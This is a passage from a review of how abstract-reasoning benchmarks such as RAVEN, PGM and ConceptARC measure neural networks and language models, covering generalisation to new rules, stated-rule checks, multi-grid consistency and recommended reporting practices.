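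Rule labels help much more when familiar rules appear in some new combinations than when the rules are new. With labels, Johnny's accuracy rises to 98.0% on new pairs of triples and new pairs of attributes, where only some combinations are new. Labels add less than six points where the rules are new, and accuracy on extrapolation falls. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey has a similar pattern for two older networks. On new pairs of attributes, labels raised WReN from 27.2% to 51.7% and MXGNet from 33.6% to 69.3%, but they did not raise either network's accuracy on extrapolation.

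A network can therefore learn to recombine rules it already knows, if its training identifies them separately. Song and Yuan acknowledge that their method requires a list of every possible rule in advance. A solver that needs such a list recognizes rules, which is a more limited ability than discovering them.

More training with wrong answers did not overcome this limit. Song and Yuan argue that a network's accuracy depends on which wrong answers it sees in training, and that seven per problem are too few. They trained their network, Johnny, to learn 256 recurring pieces of panels and reject those that did not belong in the correct answer. This raised its accuracy from 98.2% to 99.0% in the neutral regime and from 82.5% to 87.3% on interpolation. Accuracy on extrapolation barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.8%.

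There are two reasons to interpret the lowest scores cautiously. On extrapolation, the network may misread the unfamiliar sizes and colors before it gets to the rule. In the regime with new rules about shape color, the network has learned from more than a million examples to treat shape color as noise, but the test requires using it. A person new to the test would not have learned to ignore it.

In 2026, Eren and colleagues still described the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems as a central problem of the field. Researchers often don't measure it. Of the 32 methods in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's comparison, 15 have a score only for the neutral regime. Ranking networks by that score can also be misleading. MLRN scored 98.0% in the neutral regime and WReN 62.6%, but on interpolation MLRN scored 57.8% and WReN 64.4%.

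### New objects and new kinds of puzzle

Networks handle unfamiliar objects better than unfamiliar rules. Eren and colleagues trained a network on only five of 100 objects and tested it on the other 95, keeping the rules the same. It was 98.6% accurate at judging whether two objects were the same and 84.4% accurate at finding the missing member of a set of three. They had designed the network to compare objects with one another, so that what it learned would not depend on the objects themselves.

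Shi and colleagues trained UCGS-T, their network that produces the missing panel, on RAVEN and PGM, then tested it on other kinds of puzzle without further training. In an odd-one-out puzzle that used RAVEN's figures and rules, it had to find the panel that broke the pattern. It scored 33.6%, about three times the chance level of 11.1%, so some of its ability carried over.

Hardly anything transferred when the figures and rules were also new. UCGS-T scored 30.4% on another odd-one-out test (guessing gives 22.5%), 28.8% on visual analogies (25%), and 52.8% on sorting images into two groups (50%). A high RAVEN score was not a sign of better transfer. One of the simpler networks scored only 21.0% on RAVEN, about a third of UCGS-T's score, but scored slightly higher than UCGS-T on the odd-one-out puzzles with RAVEN's rules.

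OpenAI's GPT-4o beat UCGS-T on two of the three tests with new figures and rules. Shi and colleagues caution that GPT-4o may have been trained on similar puzzles. The same uncertainty affects every general-purpose model. An omission test like Li's requires control over the training data, and someone with only the finished model cannot know which rules were absent from that data.

### Asking for the rule

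Another approach is to ask the model what rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles with no answer options. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and makes the same change to a new grid.

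OpenAI's o3, reading the grids as numbers and with access to programming tools, produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the puzzles. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But for about 27% of o3's correct grids, the rule it stated either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without capturing the intended idea. The same was true of about 7% of people's correct grids. In one puzzle, the intended answer was the color in the middle, but Claude Sonnet 4 listed the number codes of the rarest colors and took the second smallest, which happened to give the correct color.

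Removing the options therefore doesn't guarantee that a correct answer comes from the intended rule. The comparison with people is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. People also never saw the number codes, which make numerical rules more likely. A model may not have used the rule it stated, although the stated rules matched the models' grids in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The three models they tested all date from 2025.

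A score can also understate how well a model grasps the rules. When o3 received the same puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. In those cases, it often seems to have understood the rule but failed to apply it.

Matrix tests could also include a question about which rules the solver used. Markers could compare the answers with the generator's list of rules, which would be easier than judging each rule by hand, as people had to do for ConceptARC. However, the list would not cover every valid rule.

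### Several problems for each rule

A solver that has found a rule should be able to apply it more than once. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of the ConceptARC type, each with three examples and ten grids to transform by the same rule. They tested eight open-weight language models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

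If the model's errors had been spread evenly at random, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰). It therefore seems to have mastered some rules. But in 70% of the puzzles it solved some grids and failed others, so on a test with one grid per puzzle it would often have appeared to know a rule that it could not apply reliably. Mondorf and colleagues did not test stronger closed models, which might be more consistent.

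The number of examples also matters. A small network trained from scratch solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% when it had 24. With only three, it may have learned a partial rule that worked on some grids but not others.

RAVEN's generator could produce sets of ten matrices that share the same rules but have different values. Requiring all ten answers to be right would largely remove the credit that solvers get for partial solutions when the options are balanced. A solver who always missed one of three varying attributes would pass only one set in 1,024, while a solver who was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 90% of the sets.

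### What to report with a matrix score

Four pieces of information make a matrix score much easier to interpret. The table lists them for SCL, using results from Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey.

| What to state | SCL |
|---|---|
| Dataset version and score | 95.0% on I-RAVEN |
| Best score with the matrix hidden | 14.2% on I-RAVEN, by CoPINet |
| How the solver's answer is scored | Each candidate separately; the highest score counts as the answer |
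| Results on unfamiliar rules | On PGM, 85.6% in the neutral regime, 27.0% on new triples and 12.7% on new rules about shape color |

A report should state whether a score is from RAVEN or I-RAVEN, because a network's scores on the two can differ widely. The score with the matrix hidden should come from a network that can compare candidates. SCL's own score would be a poor choice because SCL cannot compare them.

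Leaving out the scoring method has already caused confusion. Song and Yuan list MRNet at 96.6% on RAVEN, while Małkiński and Mańdziuk list it at 84.0%. The figures match Benny and colleagues' results for joint and single-candidate scoring, respectively, but neither table includes the scoring method.

If the solver generates its own panel, the report should also identify who or what marked it. *DIO* reports 92.6% for panels its network generated for I-RAVEN's matrices and 80.5% for PGM's neutral regime. Another network from the same project marked those panels, and related networks may miss the same errors.

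A network trained on matrices can be tested on unfamiliar rules with PGM's regimes or an omission test like Li's, but a general-purpose model has to be tested on newly invented rules, preferably with several problems for each. Every figure should also be reported with the number of problems and training runs behind it. Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, used 20 problems from each of RAVEN's seven layouts, so the standard error for a single layout can be as high as 11 points. With an error that large, only extreme differences can show which layouts are difficult for a model.
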